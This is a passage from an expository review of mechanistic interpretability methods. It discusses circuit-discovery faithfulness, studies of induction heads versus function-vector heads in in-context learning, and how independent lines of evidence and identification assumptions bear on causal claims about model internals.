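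*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that some scores later improved when researchers combined several search methods, or dropped connections that helped on some samples of the data but hurt on others. Dropping those connections, with some changes to how connections were selected, reduced the distance on the name task in GPT-2 small from EAP-IG's 0.03 to 0.02. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, it increased the distance from EAP-IG's 0.14 to 0.45.

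Other results give more reason to check individual circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested a simpler gradient method, EAP, on data similar to that used to find each circuit. With 5% of the model kept, 17 of 59 faithfulness values were below 0.3. Four of those were zero or negative, meaning the circuit did no better than ablating everything. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examined 1,680 circuits from four search methods across 14 tasks. Sometimes the circuit with the higher faithfulness score behaved worse on held-out data, even when both circuits were the same size and found by the same method. The software package *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports several ablations separately, partly because rankings can reverse between ablation methods. It also reports how much the circuit changes when the search uses a different sample of data.

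### Many circuits for one behaviour

Better scores would not show that a circuit is the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied small networks trained on Boolean functions, where they could check every candidate explanation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), Méloux's group found many circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network under causal tests. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

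Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from an earlier sequence, as in A B C D … A B C, where the answer is D. The task stayed the same, but the tokens came from four bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. The researchers extracted three circuits for each model and condition, 75 in all, and measured how many connections they had in common:

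overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366, while circuits from fresh samples of the same band overlapped by only 0.385. The low overlap between bands therefore may not mean that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

The differences hardly affected what the circuits could do. In the largest model, the researchers added the connections found in only one band to those shared by all five conditions, which raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. In every model except the smallest, connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. When the researchers swapped internal activity between prompts from different bands, the output of these models followed the swapped-in activity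 at least 94% of the time.

To check that their test would not find all circuits interchangeable, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to use a memorised table when given another. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for these two rules. In those models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and circuits for different rules by 0.211, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

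The study also shows how a test of components can fail to test composition. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the connections shared by all conditions from 0.12 to about 0.97. The right heads may have been present, but the high score came mostly from connections that were not part of the claim.

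The search is unstable, and several subgraphs may summarize one pathway equally well, so the different circuits do not prove that the model has many separate pathways. Bayat Makou and colleagues think their evidence supports both explanations for the differences but does not settle whether the model also has independent pathways. They tested one family of models, mainly on copying, with a smaller replication on grammatical agreement. They also treated each connection as the same at every token position, so they could have missed differences between positions.

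### What should stay the same

Hu and colleagues suggest that a mechanism's organisation may stay the same even when its components change. They cite work in which the algorithm behind a behaviour stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, although different components carried it out. On this view, a researcher who finds different heads in a second model should check whether some head still marks the previous token and whether a later head still uses that mark.

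The results on copying fit this view well. In the largest Pythia model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head were in the core shared by every condition. In every model except the smallest, heads with this pattern also had stronger links in their weights, through their keys, to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did. The researchers could therefore recover the same two-step organisation even though the full lists of connections differed.

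This reply does not answer Méloux and colleagues, who found different algorithms that fit the same network, not just different parts that carry out the same algorithm. It also needs a description of the organisation precise enough for an experiment to contradict. "Earlier heads send information to later heads" would be true of almost any transformer, whereas a path-patching experiment could contradict "the later head finds its target by matching its query to a mark in the keys".

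The mouse experiments by Li and colleagues (2016), described earlier, show how combining interventions can reveal organisation. Hu and colleagues list three possibilities: the two sides of the motor region maintain the plan for a movement independently, hold spare copies of it, or depend on each other. A source outside the region might also supply both sides. Simplified versions of these possibilities lead to different predictions about whether activity recovers before the animal moves.

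| Organisation | After silencing one side | After silencing both |
|---|---|---|
| Each side works independently | No recovery | No recovery |
| Each side needs the other | No recovery | No recovery |
| Either side can restore the other | Recovery | No recovery |
| An outside source restores both | Recovery | Recovery |

Recovery after silencing one side but not both fits only the third organisation. Silencing one side alone would not have ruled out an outside source, and the two-sided experiment on its own would not have ruled out the first two organisations. The evidence against an outside source is weaker than the table suggests, because such a source might have needed more time than the delay allowed.

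A transformer has no comparable recovery period within a single prediction, but researchers can use the same strategy. They can remove each component separately, remove both, and cut the connection between them, then compare the effects.

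## Induction heads: a case built on six lines of evidence

The induction circuit is one of the best understood mechanisms in language models. Researchers can state what it does and have tested how its two heads work together. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues proposed the broader idea that induction heads might produce most of the in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt, such as a few worked examples, without any change to its weights. They gave six arguments for this claim, and later ablations seemed to confirm it. The claim now looks wrong for one of the two abilities that people call in-context learning.

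### Two measures of in-context learning

The more familiar of these abilities is few-shot learning. A researcher shows the model a few examples of a task followed by an unfinished one, as in "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and checks whether it answers "Cairo". Researchers measure this ability by the model's accuracy over many such prompts.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much easier text becomes to predict as the model reads more of it:

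in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct token, in nats, averaged here over 10,000 texts. A score of −0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Later researchers usually reverse the sign, so a higher number means more learning, and call the result the token-loss difference.

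Olsson and colleagues chose this measure because it doesn't depend on which tasks a researcher picks. They acknowledged that it doesn't isolate any particular behaviour, but expected it to correlate on average with few-shot performance.

### The six arguments

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models. Some were small, with one to six layers, and half of these had attention heads but no MLPs. Others were ordinary language models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and a few had a modified architecture. The paper also suggested that similar circuits in large models go beyond exact copying and match loosely, so that when the model reaches something like A, it predicts something like whatever followed A before.

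Their first argument was about timing. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models, which cannot form these heads, never improved much. Most of the improvement was on repeated text. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name came up again, and worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the passage. Olsson and colleagues warned that a common cause might explain the timing. If models learn during this period how to make heads in different layers work together, induction heads and other useful mechanisms could appear at once.

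They then changed the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head. In the modified models, each position's key was a blend:

new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

The model learns s, which lies between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B C A B, the key at C carries information about B without a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change showed the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. This is better evidence than timing alone, because the researchers changed whether and when the heads could form. But it shows only that induction heads are enough for a large improvement, and bigger models might also use other mechanisms.

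The third argument came from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in the small models, at many points in training. Olsson and colleagues set each head's output to zero but kept later heads' attention patterns unchanged. In attention-only models, nearly all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. The researchers considered the result only suggestive for small models with MLPs, where the effects of different heads do not simply add up. They did not ablate heads in the full-scale models, where the experiment would have taken much more compute.

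The fourth argument draws on induction heads that do something more abstract than copying. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that matched repeated random sequences also helped with translation between English, French and German, by attending to the earlier word whose translation came next. Another handled lists with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right type. These examples show that an induction head can take part in such tasks, but without ablations they don't show that the model depends on it.

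The fifth argument was that finding an earlier match and copying what came next must improve some predictions, and that the same mechanism could work on abstract features as well as exact tokens. The sixth was an extrapolation from small models to large ones. They looked alike on all the measurements, so the simplest explanation was that they learned from context in the same way.

Olsson and colleagues graded each argument. The table shows their grades for the claim that induction heads produce the majority of in-context learning.

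| Argument | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changed architecture | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Examples of abstract behaviour | None | None | Plausibility |
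| Known mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Extrapolation | None | None | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence as stronger for the more modest claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning. It grades that evidence as strong and causal in both kinds of small model, and as medium in large models.

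### Ablations that seemed to confirm the claim

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ablated heads in large models and measured few-shot accuracy, neither of which the earlier ablations had done. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by how strongly each attended, in repeated random sequences, to the token that an induction head should copy. They then mean-ablated the top 1% (about ten heads in Llama-3-8B) or 3% and, as a control, the same number of random heads in the same layers.

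In one task the model had to decide whether four letters followed a repeating pattern, as "Q A Q A" does. The labels were the arbitrary words "Foo" and "Bar", so the model could learn what they meant only from the examples. The table shows accuracy with ten examples. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Intervention | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Ablate 1% of heads, chosen at random | 85.9% | 86.9% |
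| Ablate the top 1% of induction heads | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Block only the induction pattern in those heads | 65.3% | 72.1% |

For the last row, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones. This did about as much damage as removing the heads, which suggests that removal does damage by eliminating this attention pattern rather than some other function of the heads.

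They also tested ordinary language tasks and calculated how much the examples helped:

benefit = accuracy with ten examples − accuracy with none

When Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, ablating 1% of induction heads reduced the benefit of examples in the prompt by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. Ablating induction heads also reduced the benefit more than ablating random heads on every other task analysed for Llama except hate-speech detection.

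These are large effects, and Crosbie and Shutova concluded that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of in-context learning. But random heads are a weak control, as Huang's experiments on copying showed. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledged that they had not tested whether other mechanisms contributed.

### Function-vector heads

Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) had already found another mechanism, in which a model condenses the examples in its prompt into a function vector that represents the task, such as naming a country's capital. Function-vector heads produce this vector. An induction head copies a token from the prompt, whereas a function-vector head can help the model produce an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as "Cairo".

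To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt might pair Greece with Beijing and China with Athens. They then replace one head's output with its average output on correct examples of the task:

function-vector score = probability of the right answer with the head's output replaced − probability without the replacement

A head scores highly if inserting its usual output partly restores the model's ability to do the task when the examples are shuffled. Adding the outputs of several such heads gives the function vector. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) describes how to extract a function vector from a single prompt and add it to the residual stream of a prompt with no examples. If the vector encodes the task, the right answer should then become the most probable.

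The score measures a head's effect, not what the head represents. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared the heads that had the largest effects to those that represented a concept most consistently across formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The two top-20 lists hardly overlapped. So a function-vector head may be essential for a task without holding a general representation of it.

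### Ablating one kind of head and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap at all in seven models and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the others. But in most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

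The overlap between induction heads and heads that produce function vectors can mislead anyone who ablates only the top induction heads. In an invented example, a model answers 80% of few-shot questions correctly. Of the 20 heads with the highest induction scores, three also produce function vectors, and ablating each of those three lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points. Ablating all 20 lowers accuracy to 65%, which looks like good evidence that the task depends on induction, but ablating only the other 17 leaves accuracy at 80%.

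Yin and Steinhardt therefore used what they call ablation with exclusion. When they ablated one type of head, induction or function-vector, they skipped any head in the top 2% for the other type. They ablated between 1% and 20% of each model's heads. To avoid circularity, they used 26 tasks to find function-vector heads and 19 others to measure few-shot accuracy.

Without exclusion, ablating induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads did, much as Crosbie and Shutova had found. With exclusion, ablating induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters had about the same effect as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still hurt accuracy badly when the top induction heads remained. The token-loss difference, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed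 as models grew.

| Heads ablated in larger models | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, with function-vector heads spared | About the same loss as for random heads | Larger loss |
| Function-vector heads, with induction heads spared | Large loss | Smaller loss |

Model size also matters. In the smallest model (70 million parameters), the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, so a researcher who studied only small models could reasonably have concluded that induction heads were important for both measures.

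Exclusion leaves out heads that score highly on both measures, so it can't show which of their two functions the model depends on. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the effect of these mixed heads to function vectors, because heads that scored highly only for function vectors mattered a great deal and heads that scored highly only for induction did not. The inference is reasonable, but a direct test would have to remove one function from a mixed head and keep the other.

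Crosbie and Shutova's blocking experiment may not be that test, because on the letter tasks they blocked attention to labels, line breaks and colons, and function-vector heads may also need information from those tokens. Unlike in most few-shot tasks, the right answer in their tasks was always a label already in the prompt, so copying may have been more useful. Neither pair of researchers tried ablation with exclusion on the letter tasks, so induction heads may still be important for those tasks.

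In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested 17 larger models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. Removing the 12.5% of heads with the highest function-vector scores lowered accuracy by about 43 percentage points more than removing random heads. They had scored the heads on this same task, which makes a large effect more likely, and they did not ablate induction heads for comparison. So the experiment supports the view that function-vector heads are important in large models but provides little evidence about induction heads.

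### Why the two measures disagree

The token-loss difference compares two losses, so a head that lowers both equally has no effect on it. The numbers below are invented.

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.60 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| Function-vector heads removed | 2.90 | 2.50 | 0.40 |
| Induction heads removed | 2.65 | 2.40 | 0.25 |

Here the function-vector heads matter more at both positions, but only the induction heads affect the difference. A model's score can even improve because its predictions at early tokens get worse. This happened in Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models, where ablating most heads other than induction heads appeared to increase in-context learning, probably because context could help the damaged model more.

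Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in real models. They repeated ablation with exclusion on three models with about 3 billion parameters: an ordinary transformer, one that had started shallow and grown by duplicating layers during training, and one that ran the same block of layers twice. In all three, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads, while the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads. They then ablated 9% of heads and measured the damage at each token position. The damage from losing function-vector heads mostly levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. In the ordinary model, function-vector heads remained more important even for late tokens. The token-loss difference had made induction heads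 look more important because it subtracts the damage at early positions.

The other two models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one. Ablating more of these heads hurt their few-shot performance more, although function-vector heads still mattered most. Claims about which heads drive few-shot learning therefore need to specify the model's architecture as well as its size.

### Training models to copy more or less

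Ablating a trained model can't show whether it needed induction heads while it was learning, a limitation of ablation that Leavitt and Morcos pointed out. In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, and they saw no heads change in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around when induction heads formed. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism that later replaces it.

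If so, strengthening induction early in training might improve few-shot learning. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with about 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and others on text with added copying practice. Each practice snippet contained 20 random tokens followed by the same 20. The snippets came before about half of the training texts at first, and their frequency fell gradually to zero. All models of a given size received the same amount of computation.

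At the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number, but few-shot performance stayed about the same. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text did clearly better on simple tasks such as choosing an item or capitalising a word. Sabry and Belz conclude that making a mechanism more visible does not make a model depend on it.

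The largest models are weak evidence for that conclusion. At that size, the snippets did not strengthen induction. The model without them had higher peaks of induction activity in its early layers, and 12 of its heads showed some copying activity, compared with 6 in the model with them. The model with more induction activity was also the better few-shot learner, which the original hypothesis could explain. In the same model, ablating the strongest induction heads in each layer lowered performance on the simple tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. However, Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads from the ablation, so this result has the same ambiguity as Crosbie and Shutova's.

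Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with much less incentive to copy. They left a token out of the training loss whenever an induction head could have predicted it from an earlier pair, which removed 31.7% of tokens. After 5,000 steps, a model with 1 billion parameters could continue repeated random sequences only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% after ordinary training. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random gave 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens they left out, not how many.

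They then tested 34 few-shot tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a capital that does not appear in the prompt. The answer sometimes appeared among the examples by chance, so they also ran a version that prevented this.

| Average accuracy at the end of training | Ordinary training | Reduced copying |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Prompts without the right answer among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

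The model trained to copy less had only one head with a very strong induction pattern, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and did not go through the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues had described. It still developed function-vector heads and learned these tasks at about the same time. It did worse on tasks whose answers had to come from the prompt, as expected if those tasks use copying.

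The token-loss difference was misleading for this model, because it appeared to worsen during training while few-shot ability on new-answer tasks improved. When Şahin and colleagues calculated it only at positions where copying could not give the answer, the sudden jump in the ordinary model disappeared. So the jump came mostly from copying, although it had seemed to mark the arrival of in-context learning in general.

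These results make it unlikely that a model needs a sudden rise in induction before it can learn such tasks. They do not rule out that weaker induction helps, because the model kept a little of it. Accuracy was also low on many tasks, and the main comparison used one training run of each kind.

### What survives of the original claim

The account of what an induction head does has held up well. In a comment published with the original paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a test on two-layer attention-only models. His group replaced the previous-token head's attention pattern with perfect attention to the previous token, which recovered 99% of the loss caused by ablating that head. A simple rule for the induction head's attention recovered about 65%, and allowing for matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The rule is incomplete but accounts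 for most of what the head's attention does in these models. The evidence that the two heads work together as described doesn't depend on any measure of in-context learning.

The finding that induction heads affect token loss also still holds. The effect is strongest in small attention-only models, but it also appeared in larger models in the experiments with exclusion. The claim that induction heads produce most few-shot learning does not hold for ordinary models above about 1 billion parameters, at least on the tasks that Yin and Steinhardt tested.

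One could defend a looser version of the claim by counting function-vector heads as an abstract kind of induction head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* notes that Yang and colleagues (2025) call them symbolic induction heads and describe them as performing induction over abstract variables. This is close to the loose matching that Olsson and colleagues had in mind. But Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, and many function-vector heads in the trained models are not among the top heads on that test. This defence therefore changes which heads the claim is about, while most of the original evidence concerned heads that pass the test.

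Olsson and colleagues had already seen one sign of the problem. After the sudden change, the token-loss difference was about 0.4 nats in nearly all their models, from two layers to 13 billion parameters, and it stayed there for the rest of training. They listed this as an unexplained curiosity and found that larger models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. But Brown and colleagues had reported in 2020 that few-shot ability improves with model size, so a score that is about the same for small and large models is a poor measure of that ability. Checking this would have required no ablations.

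Of the six arguments, the ablations could have exposed the mistake most directly, if Olsson and colleagues had run them on large models and measured few-shot accuracy. Ablating only the induction heads would not have been enough, because when Crosbie and Shutova did that, the result seemed to confirm the claim. It would have been more useful to ablate every head in turn, rank the heads by the damage to few-shot accuracy, and check how many of the top ones were induction heads. This could have pointed to function-vector heads before they had a name. Bansal and colleagues came close in 2023, when they ranked the heads of a 66-billion-parameter model by their importance for few-shot tasks. According to Crosbie and Shutova, there was only some overlap between the important heads and those with high induction scores.

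## How lines of evidence combine

Several results supporting a claim are strong evidence only if their methods are unlikely to go wrong together. Olsson and colleagues gave six arguments about induction heads, but their claim failed for few-shot learning in larger models. Their arguments from timing, architecture and ablation all used the difference in loss between early and late tokens, so the faults of that measure affected all three.

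### Agreement between different methods

Psychologists faced this problem when they tried to measure personality. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) asked for two kinds of evidence. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with a different method of measuring the same trait. It has discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of other traits.

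One of their examples came from a study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with scores for courtesy on a word-association test. Even allowing for the test's poor reliability, the ratings seem to have reflected the method much more than they reflected courtesy.

The same check would work for attention heads. Suppose a researcher uses both ablation and patching to score every head for its role in copying and its role in recalling facts. If the ablation scores for copying agree more closely with the ablation scores for recalling facts than with the patching scores for copying, ablation is probably measuring how much removing a head harms the model in general.

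Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree. Agreement between two very similar tests shows only that a measurement is reliable. The more the tests differ, the more their agreement supports the measurement's validity. Repeating an ablation on more prompts from the same template therefore adds less than testing the claim with a different method.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across independent ways of deriving or measuring it. He explains the benefit by comparing a chain of reasoning with a set of separate arguments for one conclusion. If each of m steps or arguments has an independent probability p of failing, then

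probability that every step in the chain holds = (1 − p)ᵐ

probability that every separate argument fails = pᵐ

A claim about a circuit is true only if every connection it proposes is real. If there are five connections, each 90% likely to be real, the whole claim is only 59% likely to be true. If each connection instead had two independent lines of evidence, each with a 10% chance of being misleading, both would be misleading only 1% of the time, and the whole claim would be about 95% likely to be true.

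The benefit disappears if the methods share a mistake. Wimsatt calls the resulting agreement pseudorobustness and gives an example from biology. Twelve mathematical models seemed to show that group selection, in which some groups of organisms outlast or outreproduce others, rarely affects evolution. Michael Wade then found strong group selection in experiments with flour beetles. He re-examined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that each made group selection look weaker. Every model included at least three of these assumptions, and five models included all of them.

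### The cost of a shared flaw

An invented example shows how much a shared flaw can matter. Suppose a claim about a head starts with a 20% chance of being true. The researcher has three tests, and each passes 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × (probability of the results if true / probability of the results if false)

The starting odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the tests are independent, each pass multiplies the odds by 4, so three passes bring them to 16. That is a probability of 16/17, or 94%.

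Now suppose there is a 15% chance of a shared flaw that makes all three tests pass whether or not the claim is true. Then

probability of three passes if true = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.8³ = 0.585

probability of three passes if false = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2³ = 0.157

The odds increase by a factor of only 3.7, to 0.93, which is a probability of 48%. This is slightly less than the 50% that a single pass would give if there were no risk of a flaw.

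| Tests passed | Probability if tests are independent | Probability with a 15% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 39% |
| 2 | 80% | 49% |
| 3 | 94% | 48% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 42% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 29% |

If the tests might share a flaw that makes them pass whether or not the claim is true, more passes eventually make the claim less likely. When each test fails 20% of the time even for a true claim, ten passes in a row would be unusual, and the flaw becomes the better explanation. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) describe this effect in *Too good to be true*, using archaeological evidence, legal evidence and tests for prime numbers. They find that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach.

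A failed test can therefore be reassuring. In this example, two passes and one failure give a probability of 50%, slightly higher than three passes give, because the failure rules out the flaw. A researcher can also rule out the flaw with a control, by running the three tests on a component that should fail them. If it fails at least one, the probability of the original claim returns to 94%, provided the flaw would have affected the control too.

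A pass on a test that does not share the flaw also raises the probability. After three passes, a fourth pass on a test with the same possible flaw lowers the probability from 48% to 45%, whereas a pass on an independent test of the same quality raises it to 79%.

Researchers in other fields call the use of several methods triangulation. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) traces the idea to the sociologist Norman Denzin in 1970 and notes that later guidance recommends using several methods without specifying how to combine their results. It proposes combining the results of eleven statistical methods into a single score. A combined score for interpretability would have the problem in the table, because a count of the tests a claim has passed leaves out what those tests have in common.

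### What ablation and patching have in common

Ablation and patching both replace activity inside a running network. Weight analysis uses a component's parameters to calculate what it would do, as McDougall and colleagues did for the copy-suppression head. The methods depend on different assumptions.

| Assumption | Ablation | Patching | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The replacement does not disturb the rest of the network in misleading ways | Yes | Yes | No |
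| The chosen prompts represent the inputs that the claim covers | Yes | Yes | No |
| The chosen measure of the output reflects the claimed function | Yes | Yes | No |
| The component's inputs look the way the researcher supposes | No | No | Yes |

If ablation and patching both suggest that a head suppresses words, a badly chosen set of prompts could explain both results, but it could not explain why the head's weights also lower the logits of the words it attends to. The weights alone cannot show that the head does this often enough to matter in ordinary text, so each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other.

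Studies can also share an error because they use the same software. Huang found an indexing mistake in an existing ablation program that would have affected every study that used the program, however many models or tasks those studies covered.

It is not enough for methods to use different equipment or theories. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, show that multiplying the strength of two results, as in the calculation above, is valid if

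P(both results | claim) = P(result 1 | claim) × P(result 2 | claim)

and the same equation holds when the claim is false. In one of their examples, a detective finds a blond hair and some type A blood left by a murderer. Half of the suspects come from La Jolla, and 60% of these are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% and 40% of the others. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. Stegenga and Menon acknowledge that such cases are contrived and do not claim that they are common.

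Their historical cases are closer to what happens in interpretability. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw a structure they called the mesosome inside bacteria, using electron and light microscopes and several ways of preserving the cells. Most later concluded that their sample preparation had created it. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty had six kinds of evidence that DNA could pass traits between bacteria, but all six came from material purified in the same way. Critics replied that the material could have contained enough protein to explain the results. The conclusion about DNA turned out to be right, so a shared weakness is a reason to be less confident in a claim but doesn't refute it.

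Philosophers disagree about whether probabilistic independence is the right idea. In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach thinks it misses the diversity that matters and suggests an account based on eliminating alternatives. Stegenga and Menon agree with him that when a claim is false, a rival explanation can make several results likely at once. For example, a head might pass a name's position to later heads without copying the name itself. Ablating the head and patching it would both change the answer, even though the claim that it copies names would be false. Measuring the head's direct effect would distinguish the two explanations better than a third experiment of the same kind.

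### Validation and identification

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the limits of repeated testing with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Someone could look at them, weigh them and pick them up any number of times without finding a difference, because only a magnet can reveal it. In interpretability, too, many successful tests may fail to distinguish between two explanations.

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers often overlook this limit. They distinguish validation, which measures how well an explanation performs on some test, from identification, which establishes that the results support that explanation and not its rivals. Identification always depends on assumptions, which may remain untested even when an explanation scores well.

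| Evidence that researchers report | Assumption that the evidence leaves untested |
|---|---|
| Patching a component changes the output | The effect does not run through a dormant or parallel pathway |
| Activating a sparse-autoencoder feature changes behaviour | The feature is one of the model's own basic units, not just one of many possible ways to divide its activity |
| Interchange interventions give the predicted answers | The search found a real match between network and algorithm |
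| Ablating one component has no effect | The network does not spread the information over many components |

These assumptions can fail. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, so researchers could not treat either set as the model's only basic units.

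Lin and Liu propose that a paper say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, and list its assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, the paper should provide a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption fails, or a description of evidence that would count against it. They borrow this practice from econometrics, where researchers still disagree about causes but can see which assumptions they disagree about.

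In an audit of ten interpretability papers, none had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two questions, and three partly did so. The two that kept the questions separate were mainly critiques of existing methods.

The audit can't show how common the problem is, because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them. Some of the judgements are also debatable. For example, Lin and Liu recorded no test in Wang and colleagues' paper that could have counted against its claim, but Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit for the name task was complete and reported large failures.

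A second audit of 30 papers also found no sections dedicated to assumptions. This result is nearly meaningless, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and such a section would normally be in the main text. Under a strict rule, 19 of the papers substituted validation for identification, and under a looser rule 26 did. The two coders often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions.

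The argument is stronger than the audits. Sutter and colleagues got perfect interchange scores in networks with random weights, which shows that a high score need not identify an algorithm. But some validation tests do examine an assumption. Makelov and colleagues, for example, tested for a dormant pathway by removing the part of a direction that later components could not read. A new test of this kind adds more evidence than a higher score on an old one. Naming the assumptions also helps readers judge how likely a shared flaw is, which the calculation above assumed to be 15%.

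### Three levels of claim

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's three levels, described earlier, to decide whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. Their hypothetical examples include the following.

| Level | Experiment | Justified claim | Unjustified claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe reads the sentiment of a text from layer 12 with 92% accuracy | Sentiment is decodable from layer 12 | Layer 12 computes sentiment |
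| Intervention | Replacing one head's activity changes answers on the name task | Changing this head affects the answers on the tested prompts | This head is the mechanism for the task |
| Counterfactual | In one run of "The Eiffel Tower is in", layer 5 takes its value from "The Colosseum is in" | In this run, the model would have answered "Rome" | Layer 5 encodes location |

Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching does not reach the third level, because a counterfactual requires a model of what stays fixed in that particular run. This seems too strict for a network in which every value can be inspected. Without random sampling, the input and weights determine the whole computation, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one value changed and observe the result. But the researcher still has to decide what else to hold fixed, and the result may depend on whether backup heads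 can respond.

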